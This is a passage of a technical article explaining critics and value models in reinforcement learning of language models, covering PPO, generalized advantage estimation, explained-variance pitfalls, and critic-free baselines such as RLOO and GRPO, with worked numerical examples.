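# Value models and critics in reinforcement learning of language models

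## What is a critic, and why did language-model training adopt one?

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a neural network that predicts how well a task in progress will turn out. For a language model, the critic reads the prompt and the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and outputs a single number that estimates the reward the finished answer will earn. The training algorithm uses these estimates to determine which parts of an answer to make more or less likely.

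Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model generates answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from a second network trained to imitate human judgments, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the result of a math problem with the known solution. An answer can be thousands of tokens long, but the reward usually comes only once, after the last token, so it doesn't show which tokens helped. This is called the credit assignment problem. A critic is one way to address it, and language-model training adopted critics from older work on simulated robots and games.

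### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning to text, researchers treat writing an answer as a chain of decisions, one per token. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual version. The *state* $s_t$, or prefix, is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The *action* $a_t$ is the next token. The *policy* $\pi$ is the language model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. Appending the chosen token to the prefix gives the next state with certainty, so all the randomness in an answer comes from sampling tokens. The reward is zero for every token except the last.

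One complete answer sampled from the policy is a *rollout*. The *return* from a state is the total reward that the rollout collects from there onward; with a single reward at the end, every state along the rollout has the same return. The *value* of a state is the expected return if the current policy finishes the answer:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{return} \mid s_t\right]$$

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability of success. It depends on the policy as well as the text. Half a proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one, and its value changes as training changes the model.

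The *advantage* of a token measures how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. Because the next state is certain, the advantage is a difference between neighbouring values, plus any reward paid at that step:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A token that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 has an advantage of 0.4. Large jumps are rare, at least in mathematics. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the probability of success before and after each reasoning step on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all.

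The most direct way to estimate a value is to let the model finish the answer many times. A *Monte Carlo value estimate* is the average return of $K$ continuations sampled from the same state. Text makes this easy, because feeding a prefix back to the model restores the state exactly, whereas most reinforcement learning environments allow a restart only from the beginning. The estimate has no systematic error, and its random error shrinks as $K$ grows. For a right-or-wrong reward with true success probability $p$, the standard error is

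$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.5 with one continuation, 0.17 with nine, and 0.031 with 256, the number Kazemnejad and colleagues used as their reference for the true value. Sampling 256 continuations from every state of a 1,000-token answer requires 256,000 further completions. A critic estimates the value at every token in a single pass through a network, but its errors may be systematic, in which case more sampling would not average them out.

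### Value models, reward models and process reward models

A *value model* is any learned predictor of value, and a critic is a value model that trains alongside the policy and is used in its updates. Both are easy to confuse with a *reward model*, which scores finished answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical reward model. Human labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a network so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. The score depends on the text, regardless of who wrote it. A value model instead predicts the score that the current policy will eventually receive. At the first state, its only input is the prompt, so it must average over everything the policy might write.

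A *process reward model* scores individual reasoning steps, for instance by judging whether a line of algebra is valid. A valid line may be a correct detour that doesn't raise the chance of success, and its validity doesn't depend on which model continues from there. The distinction from a value model is less clear in practice, because some researchers label the training steps automatically by sampling continuations from them, which makes the labels value estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, saying that work on step-level scorers aims to develop new rewards, while value estimation helps optimize a reward already chosen.

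### The policy gradient and its baseline

Policy gradient methods improve a model by estimating which small change to its weights $\theta$ would raise the expected reward. The estimate takes the form

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The first factor is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more probable. The advantage sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the direction.

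The true advantages are unknown, so the algorithm needs a stand-in. The crudest is the return itself. With rewards of 1 and 0, using the return raises the probability of every token in a correct answer, including any mistakes, and makes no update for wrong answers. The errors cancel over enough rollouts, so the average update is in the right direction, but the update from any one batch is very noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that this noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later actions.

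Subtracting a *baseline* from the return reduces the noise without changing the average. The proof takes one line. In a fixed state, a baseline $b(s_t)$ contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, b(s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

since the probabilities always add up to one. The argument works for any baseline, however foolish, on one condition: it may depend on everything that came before the token, but not on the token itself. A natural choice is the value of the state. A correct answer then pushes its tokens up only as far as success was better than expected, and a failure pushes them down.

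This is where the critic comes in. Its weights $\phi$ train by regression on the observed returns $G_t$, with the squared-error loss

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. With right-or-wrong rewards the critic never sees a probability during training. Every prefix of a successful answer carries the target 1, and every prefix of a failed one the target 0. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of the targets, so a critic that saw the same state often enough would settle on its success rate. But a long prefix seldom occurs twice, so the critic has to generalize from prefixes that merely resemble one another.

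### Generalized advantage estimation

A critic can do more than serve as a baseline. If its predictions are good, the value of the next state already contains the long-run effect of a token, and everything that happens afterwards is noise that the algorithm could ignore. Schulman and colleagues built their method, generalized advantage estimation or GAE, on this idea. The building block is the one-step residual, the change in predicted value across one token plus any reward paid there:

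$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

with $\hat V$ set to zero once the answer has ended. The estimated advantage is a weighted sum of the present residual and all later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The original formula also has a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks delayed rewards. Language-model training commonly sets it to 1, and it drops out. That leaves $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step residual survives. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum telescopes: every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is the return minus the predicted value of the present state,

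$$\hat A_t = G_t - \hat V(s_t)$$

Suppose an answer passes through four states with predicted values 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and then earns a reward of 1. The table gives the advantage of the token chosen in each state.

| State | Predicted value | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.425 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
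| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the predictions are right, the second token accounts for nearly all the change in the expected outcome, and the one-step column gives it nearly all the credit. At $\lambda = 1$ the first token receives just as much credit as the second, though it didn't change the expected outcome. Averaging over many rollouts corrects this, because half the answers that pass through the second state fail and give the first token −0.5 instead.

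If the critic predicts 0.7 for the third state, whose true value is 0.9, the second token's advantage at $\lambda = 0$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 every time the policy reaches that state. The error does not cancel, because the third state contains the second token, and a different token would have led to a different state with a different error or none. The condition on baselines therefore no longer holds, and the update points in a wrong direction on average.

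At $\lambda = 1$ the second token's advantage stays at 0.5, since the faulty prediction never enters it. The third token's advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but the advantage of every other token the model might have chosen in that state also rises by 0.2, and the one-line proof above shows that such a constant has no effect on the average. The constant does add noise. For a state with a 90% chance of success, the mean squared size of the advantage is 0.09 with the correct baseline, 0.13 with a baseline of 0.7, and 0.9 with no baseline. So at $\lambda = 1$ even a rather poor critic is better than none, and its errors cannot bias the policy's updates.

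When $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimate relies on *bootstrapping*, the use of value estimates to compute other estimates. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) note in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that, for language models, a smaller $\lambda$ can reduce variance but leaves the advantage biased and more sensitive to critic error. In long answers, early tokens depend heavily on the critic. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the last residual, the only one that contains the actual reward, has a weight of 0.006 for a token 100 positions earlier, so a poorly initialized critic can dominate the training signal for early tokens. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than variance because more data reduces noise, while a biased update may fail to converge or may converge to a poor solution however much data it gets.

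Their experiments nonetheless favoured values somewhat below 1. Learning was fastest with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98 on a simulated cart balancing a pole, and between 0.96 and 0.99 on a simulated walking biped; pure one-step advantages did badly. These tasks gave a reward every hundredth of a second, so the critic's predictions were regularly checked against actual rewards. A mathematics answer gets only one reward, at the end. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ between 0.95 and 1 on mathematics problems, they settled on 1, which meant the critic served only as a baseline in their runs.

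### PPO in outline

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, combines these pieces in a training loop. The current policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward source scores them. The critic assigns a value to every prefix, and GAE turns the values and rewards into advantages. PPO then updates the policy using the advantages and the critic using the returns, and repeats the loop with new answers.

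The loop typically makes several small updates on each batch, and during these the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers. PPO limits the drift. It looks at the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's new probability and its old one, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at the two bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability passes 0.12. With a negative advantage the push ends at 0.08. Many implementations apply a similar clip to the critic, so that its predictions cannot jump too far in one round.

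The advantages in each round must come from the critic as it was before that round's update. Schulman and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where the critic first fitted the new batch perfectly, every residual would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

### The critic in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Critics entered mainstream language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. The standard example is InstructGPT, a set of instruction-following models that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, trained the reward model on rankings, and then ran PPO against the reward model's scores. Their method followed earlier OpenAI work on summarization, and they adopted the critic as part of PPO.

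Their critic began as a copy of the reward model. In both networks, a small output layer that produces one number replaces the layer that normally scores every token in the vocabulary. In the critic, this layer is called the *value head*. When there is no reward model, as with automatically checked mathematics, the critic usually starts as the fine-tuned language model with a new value head. Both approaches are meant to leave the critic less to learn by starting from a network already trained on text.

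Ouyang and colleagues used a critic of 6 billion parameters for policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion. The largest policy was therefore about thirty times the size of its critic. They had also tried reward models of 175 billion parameters, which could potentially predict preferences better. But training these was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for a critic, and a critic of that size would have needed much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter versions led to equally strong policies. Using one size throughout also made the policies easier to compare.

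The return that this critic learned to predict was more than the reward model's score. To stop the policy from drifting into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, Ouyang and colleagues charged a penalty at every token, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. In its common form the penalty is

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

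where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ was 0.02. With penalties along the way, the return differs from one state to the next, and the value of a prefix is the expected final score minus the penalties still to come. Nor is it a probability, since the reward model's scores have no natural bounds. Kazemnejad and colleagues moved the penalty out of the reward and into the policy's loss function, so their critic had only the correctness of the answer to predict. Two critics can thus have the same architecture and quite different targets.

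Ouyang and colleagues describe the task as a "bandit" environment, meaning a problem with a single decision. The model receives a prompt and produces a whole response, and the episode ends. Taken literally, that would leave the critic only one state to evaluate, the prompt. But the per-token penalty and the use of GAE treat each token as a separate decision. The field has used both views since, and much of the dispute over critics is about whether the token-by-token view is worth the added complexity.

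A critic adds considerably to the memory and computation that training needs. PPO in this form uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the frozen reference model for the KL penalty. For a policy of 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that an equally large critic and its optimizer (the running statistics that training keeps for each weight) need 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter, which doubles the memory used in training. The critic also needs its own passes through the network, first to predict and again to learn. In the robot experiments of 2015, the critic had only three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, so it needed very little memory or computation. When the task was to get a simulated biped to stand up, every version with a critic beat a baseline that ignored the state. Language-model training adopted the same design with a far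 larger critic, which is one reason why later methods such as GRPO, which uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline, were well received.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how much the critic's starting point matters, using a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model trained on Chinese prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They doubted that a reward model makes an ideal critic, since it has learned to score whole responses and a critic must give feedback at every step. So they compared a critic initialized from the reward model with one initialized from the fine-tuned language model plus a random value head. In a third variant, they trained the critic alone until its loss approached zero before updating the policy. The first two starting points converged to similar results and differed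 only in numerical stability early in training. Training the critic in advance made the run steadier, and they recommended it as a general practice.

The evidence for this finding is limited to training curves from a single model size. The runs were generally stopped before reaching their best results, and they used a learned reward rather than a checkable one. Zheng and colleagues also warn in the same work that rewards and losses can look healthy while human judges see no improvement in the answers. Two critics that produce similar curves could both be good or both be poor, and telling which requires comparing their predictions with the success rates the policy actually achieves from the same prefixes.

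## What do token-level critics get right, and what do they get wrong?

Token-level critics are fairly good at predicting which problems a policy can solve, but poor at identifying which steps in an answer raised or lowered the chance of success. Credit assignment depends on identifying those steps. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and from models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

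### Predictions against measured success rates

Researchers can check a critic's predictions against Monte Carlo value estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for critics from PPO runs on MATH. Their largest policy was DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model specialized in mathematics. They split its answers into reasoning steps and estimated the true value after each step from 256 continuations. They then compared this reference value with the critic's prediction and with a Monte Carlo estimate from fewer continuations. Their own training method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with such smaller estimates, which use nine continuations by default.

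The critic often gave high values to states from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to states from which it almost always succeeded. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while that of the Monte Carlo estimates stayed between 70% and 90% throughout training.

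At a success probability of 0.5, the tolerance is only 1.6 times the reference's standard error of 0.031. Noise in the reference would therefore make a critic that predicted exactly 0.5 count as wrong about 11% of the time.

Averaging nine continuations gives a much coarser estimate, because the result is always a multiple of 1/9. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, both outside the tolerance. A nine-sample estimate lands within 0.05 of the true value about 39% of the time if that value is 0.9, and about 91% of the time if it is 0.99. For these estimates to fall within the tolerance 70% to 90% of the time overall, most steps must have had true values close to 0 or 1. The critic therefore probably falls short partly because it doesn't assign values close enough to 0 or 1 when an answer is almost certain to fail or succeed.

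A critic with inaccurate values could still rank steps correctly, which would be enough for many purposes. To test this, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic ranked the step with the highest true value first. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that rate for most of training and improved only slightly. The Monte Carlo estimates identified the best step with high accuracy throughout.

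Most steps barely change the chance of success, so the five candidates must often have had nearly equal values, and choosing the wrong one then made little difference. Ties may also have favoured the Monte Carlo estimates, depending on how the test counted them, since five steps that all lead to certain success receive the same estimate. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the steps did differ in value and that the critic missed those differences.

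The critic's error also grew over the course of the answer, while the error of the Monte Carlo estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble the training data, but has trouble generalizing to later steps, which are more diverse. Consistent with this, VinePPO learned faster when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied. PPO did not, and its training diverged at a temperature of 1.0.

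However, the error would grow even without memorization, as long as the critic's predictions change too little in response to what the policy writes. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and the critic predicts 0.5 at every token. This is exactly right at the start, but the true value moves toward 1 or 0 as the answer proceeds, and by the last token the critic is off by 0.5 every time. The Monte Carlo error shrinks as the answer proceeds because continuations agree once the outcome is settled. Memorization may explain why the critic's predictions change too little, but the growth in error is not itself evidence of memorization. Comparing the critic's error on training problems and unseen ones would be a better test.

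### Explained variance and its traps

The usual summary of a critic's quality is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in a target that the predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\text{Var}(\text{target})}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, one that always outputs the same number scores 0, and one that does worse than a constant scores below 0. The critics that could not rank steps in VinePPO's tests scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Kazemnejad and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the critics were well trained, which makes the near-chance rankings look puzzling.

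The puzzle disappears once the variation between prompts is separated from the variation within an answer. Take an invented example with two equally frequent prompts, one that the policy solves 90% of the time and one that it solves 10% of the time. Half of all answers succeed, so the variance of the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now take a *prompt-only critic*, which outputs 0.9 at every token of every answer to the easy prompt and 0.1 at every token of every answer to the hard one. The variance that remains within each prompt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the explained variance is

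$$1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64$$

This critic gives the same value to every step of an answer, so it cannot rank steps at all.

The example uses observed rewards as the target. The figure of 0.7 to 0.9 has a different target, since Kazemnejad and colleagues computed it against the true values estimated from many continuations. That makes a high score easier for a prompt-only critic. To see why, split the reward's variance for one prompt into two parts with the law of total variance, which *EasyPPO* (2026) applies to unfinished answers:

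$$\text{Var}(R \mid \text{prompt}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(R \mid s_t)\right] + \text{Var}\left(V(s_t)\right)$$

The left side is 0.09 for both prompts. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after the prefix $s_t$, and the second is the spread of true values among prefixes of that length. Between the start and end of the answer, the first term falls from 0.09 to zero and the second rises from zero to 0.09.

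The variance of true values between the two prompts is 0.16, because each prompt's average lies 0.4 from the overall mean. A prompt-only critic explains only this variance. Against true values, it therefore scores 0.16/0.16 = 1 at the start and 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 at the end. Midway, where the variance within prompts is 0.04, it scores 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. So in this example, a prompt-only critic never scores below 0.64 against true values, and a critic can score between 0.7 and 0.9 without any information about steps.

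This does not prove that the VinePPO critics captured only the difficulty of each prompt. Real problem sets have a different mix of difficulties from the two-prompt example, and if the policy solved every problem half the time, a prompt-only critic would have zero explained variance. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) makes a more direct comparison between learned critics fitted to a fixed value function and a baseline that uses the average reward of eight answers to a prompt as its prediction for every state. It concludes that the average is an insufficient approximation. However, an eight-answer average is a noisy measure of difficulty, and in the two-prompt example this noise would lower explained variance from 0.64 to about 0.60.

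Knowing only a prompt's difficulty is useful, because a baseline of 0.9 for an easy problem and 0.1 for a hard one removes much of the noise from policy updates. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the return minus the prediction, so explained variance on observed returns is the share of the return's variance that the critic removes from the advantages. But training can get this benefit without a critic because, as *Le Critique* (2026) points out, the true value of the bare prompt equals the expected average reward of other answers to the same prompt. A critic has to distinguish states within an answer to offer more than that.

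Small errors can also make a critic misrank steps while hardly affecting its explained variance. If the true values have a variance of 0.20 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, its explained variance is 0.89. But if a step raises the chance of success by 0.05 and the errors before and after it are independent, the critic predicts the right sign for the change only 59% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are probably correlated, which would make the sign right more often, but explained variance doesn't measure that correlation.

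A critic's explained variance can be almost meaningless, depending on the target used to compute it. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With $\lambda = 0.99$, they computed the critic's target partly from the critic's own earlier predictions. Explained variance against this bootstrapped target quickly approached 1, but training remained unstable.

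At $\lambda = 0.99$, the actual reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in the target for a token 1,000 positions before the end. The rest of the target is a weighted average of the old critic's predictions for later positions in the same answer. A critic whose predictions change slowly will match that average whether or not its predictions are right. The table shows this for the two-prompt example, with a prompt-only critic and with one that swaps the two averages.

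| Prediction | EV on observed returns | EV on true values, from start to end of the answer | EV on bootstrapped targets, 1,000 tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the easy prompt, 0.1 for the hard one | 0.64 | 1 to 0.64 | nearly 1 |
| 0.1 for the easy prompt, 0.9 for the hard one | −1.92 | −3 to −1.92 | nearly 1 |

When Qi and colleagues switched the target to the observed reward, the reported explained variance fell to a plausible level and training became more stable.

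Papers also use different formulas for explained variance. Qi and colleagues use the variance of the errors, as in the definition above, so a critic whose predictions are all 0.3 too high scores the same as it would without that offset. Kazemnejad and colleagues use the squared errors, so an offset lowers the critic's score. Two explained variances are comparable only if they are computed with the same target and formula.

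### Changes within one answer

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and compared the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values over the course of individual answers. The Monte Carlo values often jumped between neighbouring reasoning states, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction, which they call *value flattening*. Their main illustration exaggerates the contrast because they chose answers with large jumps. But a plot of predicted against measured changes showed the same pattern, with the measured changes spread over a broad range and the predicted ones clustered near zero.

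During training, this critic became better at telling successful answers from failed ones. Li and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful answer has a higher average prediction than a randomly chosen failed one. Meanwhile, the share of the variation in predictions that lay within answers fell. It is hard to say how much of the improvement went beyond learning which prompts are difficult. If the AUC pools answers to different prompts, even the prompt-only critic in the two-prompt example scores 0.90.

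Li and colleagues also tested whether flattening occurs outside language models and how it depends on the number of possible states. They used FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and compared the critic's predictions with the true value of every cell. The predictions were again too smooth, and became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. However, the training settings were the same for every grid size, so a larger grid probably also meant less experience per cell.

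Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, asked the simpler question of whether the critic correctly predicts if the chance of success went up or down. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, with PPO on mathematics problems and examined it after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 updates. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight answers to each of the same 64 training problems. They estimated the true value at nine points along every answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, using 128 continuations per point. They then checked whether each estimated change between neighbouring points had the same sign as the change the critic predicted.

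The critic's predicted change in the chance of success had the same sign as the measured change 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is about as good as random guessing. In one answer, the policy correctly derived that $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then wrongly wrote that the only solution was $x = 0$. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. In another answer, a correct counting step raised the measured chance by 0.430, but the critic predicted a fall.

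Noise in the reference explains some of this. If a step has no real effect, the sign of its measured change is random, and no critic can predict it. Wang and colleagues left out changes of exactly zero and repeated the analysis with only changes larger than one standard error. This filter is lenient, since about a third of truly zero changes would pass it by chance, but it should have raised the score noticeably if a good critic were scoring poorly because of noise.

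The critic judged the direction of changes about as badly when the policy was frozen, so the difficulty of keeping up with a changing policy doesn't seem to explain its poor accuracy. In a separate experiment meant to compare critic designs, Wang and colleagues froze a policy and trained new critics for it. The ordinary critic had a sign accuracy of 50.51% (95% confidence interval 49.15% to 51.79%), or 51.19% when counting only changes above one standard error. Their redesigned critic reached only 52.71% and 53.94% on the two measures.

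The decline from 50% to 46% is harder to interpret than the near-chance level. The number of nonzero changes fell from 2,765 to 1,991 of 4,096 between the first and last checkpoints, presumably because more answers were already settled at both points. The two percentages therefore cover different mixes of steps. If the 1,991 changes were independent, 45.91% would be 3.7 standard errors below chance, but changes within one answer are related, and there were only 64 problems. Also, when predictions are nearly flat, a slight drift determines their sign, so a critic whose predictions drift downward will score below 50% if most of the real changes are upward. This could explain the result, though Wang and colleagues do not test it.

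The effect of such errors on training depends on $\lambda$. In this PPO run it was 1, so wrong predictions added noise to the policy's updates but no bias. If the critic predicted 0.5 after the false claim about $\sin^2 x$, each later token would have an advantage of −0.5, even though the solution had already failed and those tokens made no difference. With $\lambda = 0$ and the false claim treated as a single action, its advantage would be the change in the critic's prediction, +0.036, so the update would make the mistake slightly more likely.

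*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes preliminary experiments that tried to use a PPO critic's value as a measure of confidence in each claim. The value did not fall at an error that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the answer verified a conclusion or adopted a promising approach, but not at the earlier steps that had produced the conclusion. The paper compares the critic to a classifier of meaning, which suggests that the critic reacts to how the text presents its progress. The paper's examples are two sample answers, so this evidence is anecdotal.

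They attribute the problem to the critic's objective, which is to predict final success rather than the correctness of the current step. This explanation is fair when the policy often notices and repairs its mistakes, since a repairable error hardly lowers the true value. But it can't explain cases like the false claim about $x$, where the policy's chance of success fell sharply at the error. An accurate predictor of final success would have shown that drop immediately.

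### Evidence from outside mathematics

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *From Outcomes to Steps* on language agents, models that act over many turns in an environment. They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They sampled several candidate actions from the same point in a task, continued the task several times from each action, and checked how often the critic ranked a pair of actions in the same order as their measured returns. They also computed explained variance. Both measures were worse for decisions farther from the end of the task, and the critic's ranking was close to chance for the farthest third. The ranking improved overall during training, but not steadily.

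In VinePPO, by contrast, the critic became less accurate toward the end of an answer. The opposite trends could come from a difference in either measures or settings, and no experiment so far separates the two. Absolute error can grow simply because true values move away from the average, while ordering accuracy depends on differences between alternatives. In a household environment, the state includes the results of earlier actions, which give the critic outside evidence of progress near the end, whereas a mathematics answer contains only the policy's own text, where a wrong line can look as convincing as a right one.

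The evidence on explained variance is more favourable in tool use. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports final explained variance on held-out trajectories of 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter one. At both sizes, the proposed method, which assigns credit to segments of a trajectory, overtook ordinary PPO at about the time its critic's score passed 0.60. The researchers argue that a higher score makes differences between two predictions more trustworthy. That is true only if the differences are large compared with the critic's errors, which is plausible when a tool call can return the decisive piece of information. The timing of the crossover is weaker evidence, because critics and policies both tend to improve during training.

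No study appears to have made a comparable measurement for critics trained on human-preference rewards, the setting in which critics were first used with language models. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) come closest in *VRPO*. They trained dialogue models against a learned reward model and evaluated the critic by its explained variance on observed returns and by its error against a bootstrapped target. Neither metric measures whether a critic can rank steps, and Zhu and colleagues treat both as relative indicators of training quality. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, with a second model grading the responses against a written rubric. Their ordinary critic had low explained variance. Giving a critic the rubric raised the explained variance but did not improve the policy.

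Researchers could run the same test for preference rewards by sampling continuations from a prefix, scoring each with the reward model, and averaging the scores. The best-of-five test would carry over, but the 0.05 tolerance would not, because reward-model scores have no fixed range. The whole comparison would also be worth running on larger models. Qi and colleagues trained models with 30 billion parameters but did not compare those critics with repeated continuations from the same prefix, so the near-chance rankings have been shown only for small models.

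## How do GRPO and Monte Carlo methods manage without a critic?

Methods that drop the critic estimate values by generating more text. GRPO and its relatives sample several answers to the same prompt and use the average reward as a baseline. This average reflects how hard the prompt is for the policy, which is also what critics learn best, but it doesn't distinguish between steps within an answer. Monte Carlo methods such as VinePPO also sample continuations from points inside an answer, so they can credit individual steps, but this requires generating far more text. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The main exception is the early work on RLOO, which used summaries and dialogue.

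### The group baseline

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the token whose probability it helps to adjust. The rewards of other answers to the same prompt meet this condition, because the policy samples each answer independently. If $b_{-i}$ is any quantity computed from the other answers to prompt $x$, its contribution to the update for answer $y_i$ is

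$$\mathbb{E}\left[b_{-i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[b_{-i}\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right] = 0$$

The expectation splits into a product because the answers are independent, and the second factor is zero for the same reason as in the single-token proof. The value of the bare prompt is a natural quantity to subtract, and the average reward of the other answers is an unbiased estimate of it.

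Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought this idea into RLHF as REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, an estimator that Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, with neither a critic nor clipping. For $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

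Each answer is both a training example and part of the baseline for the others, so no sample goes to waste. The baseline is noisy, but less so than one might expect. With right-or-wrong rewards and success probability $p$, the mean squared size of the advantage is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{G}{G-1}$$

For a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, this is 0.103 with eight answers. Using the prompt's exact value as the baseline would give 0.09, and using no baseline would give 0.9. Eight answers therefore work nearly as well as a critic that predicts each prompt's success rate exactly but uses no other information.

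### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, came out in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath models and became the usual method for training reasoning models. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the critic-based advantage with

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards, including the answer's own. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, leaves out the division, because, as Qi and colleagues explain, it can change how much weight each prompt gets:

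$$\hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \mu$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| Method | Baseline for a correct answer | Baseline for a wrong answer | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2/7 = 0.286 | 3/7 = 0.429 | +0.71 | −0.43 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.375 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
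| GRPO | 0.375 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

These GRPO figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. Code that divides by $G - 1$ gives +1.21 and −0.72.

Kazemnejad and colleagues note that GRPO's estimate is biased because each answer's own reward enters its baseline. On its own, that bias is harmless. A little algebra shows that

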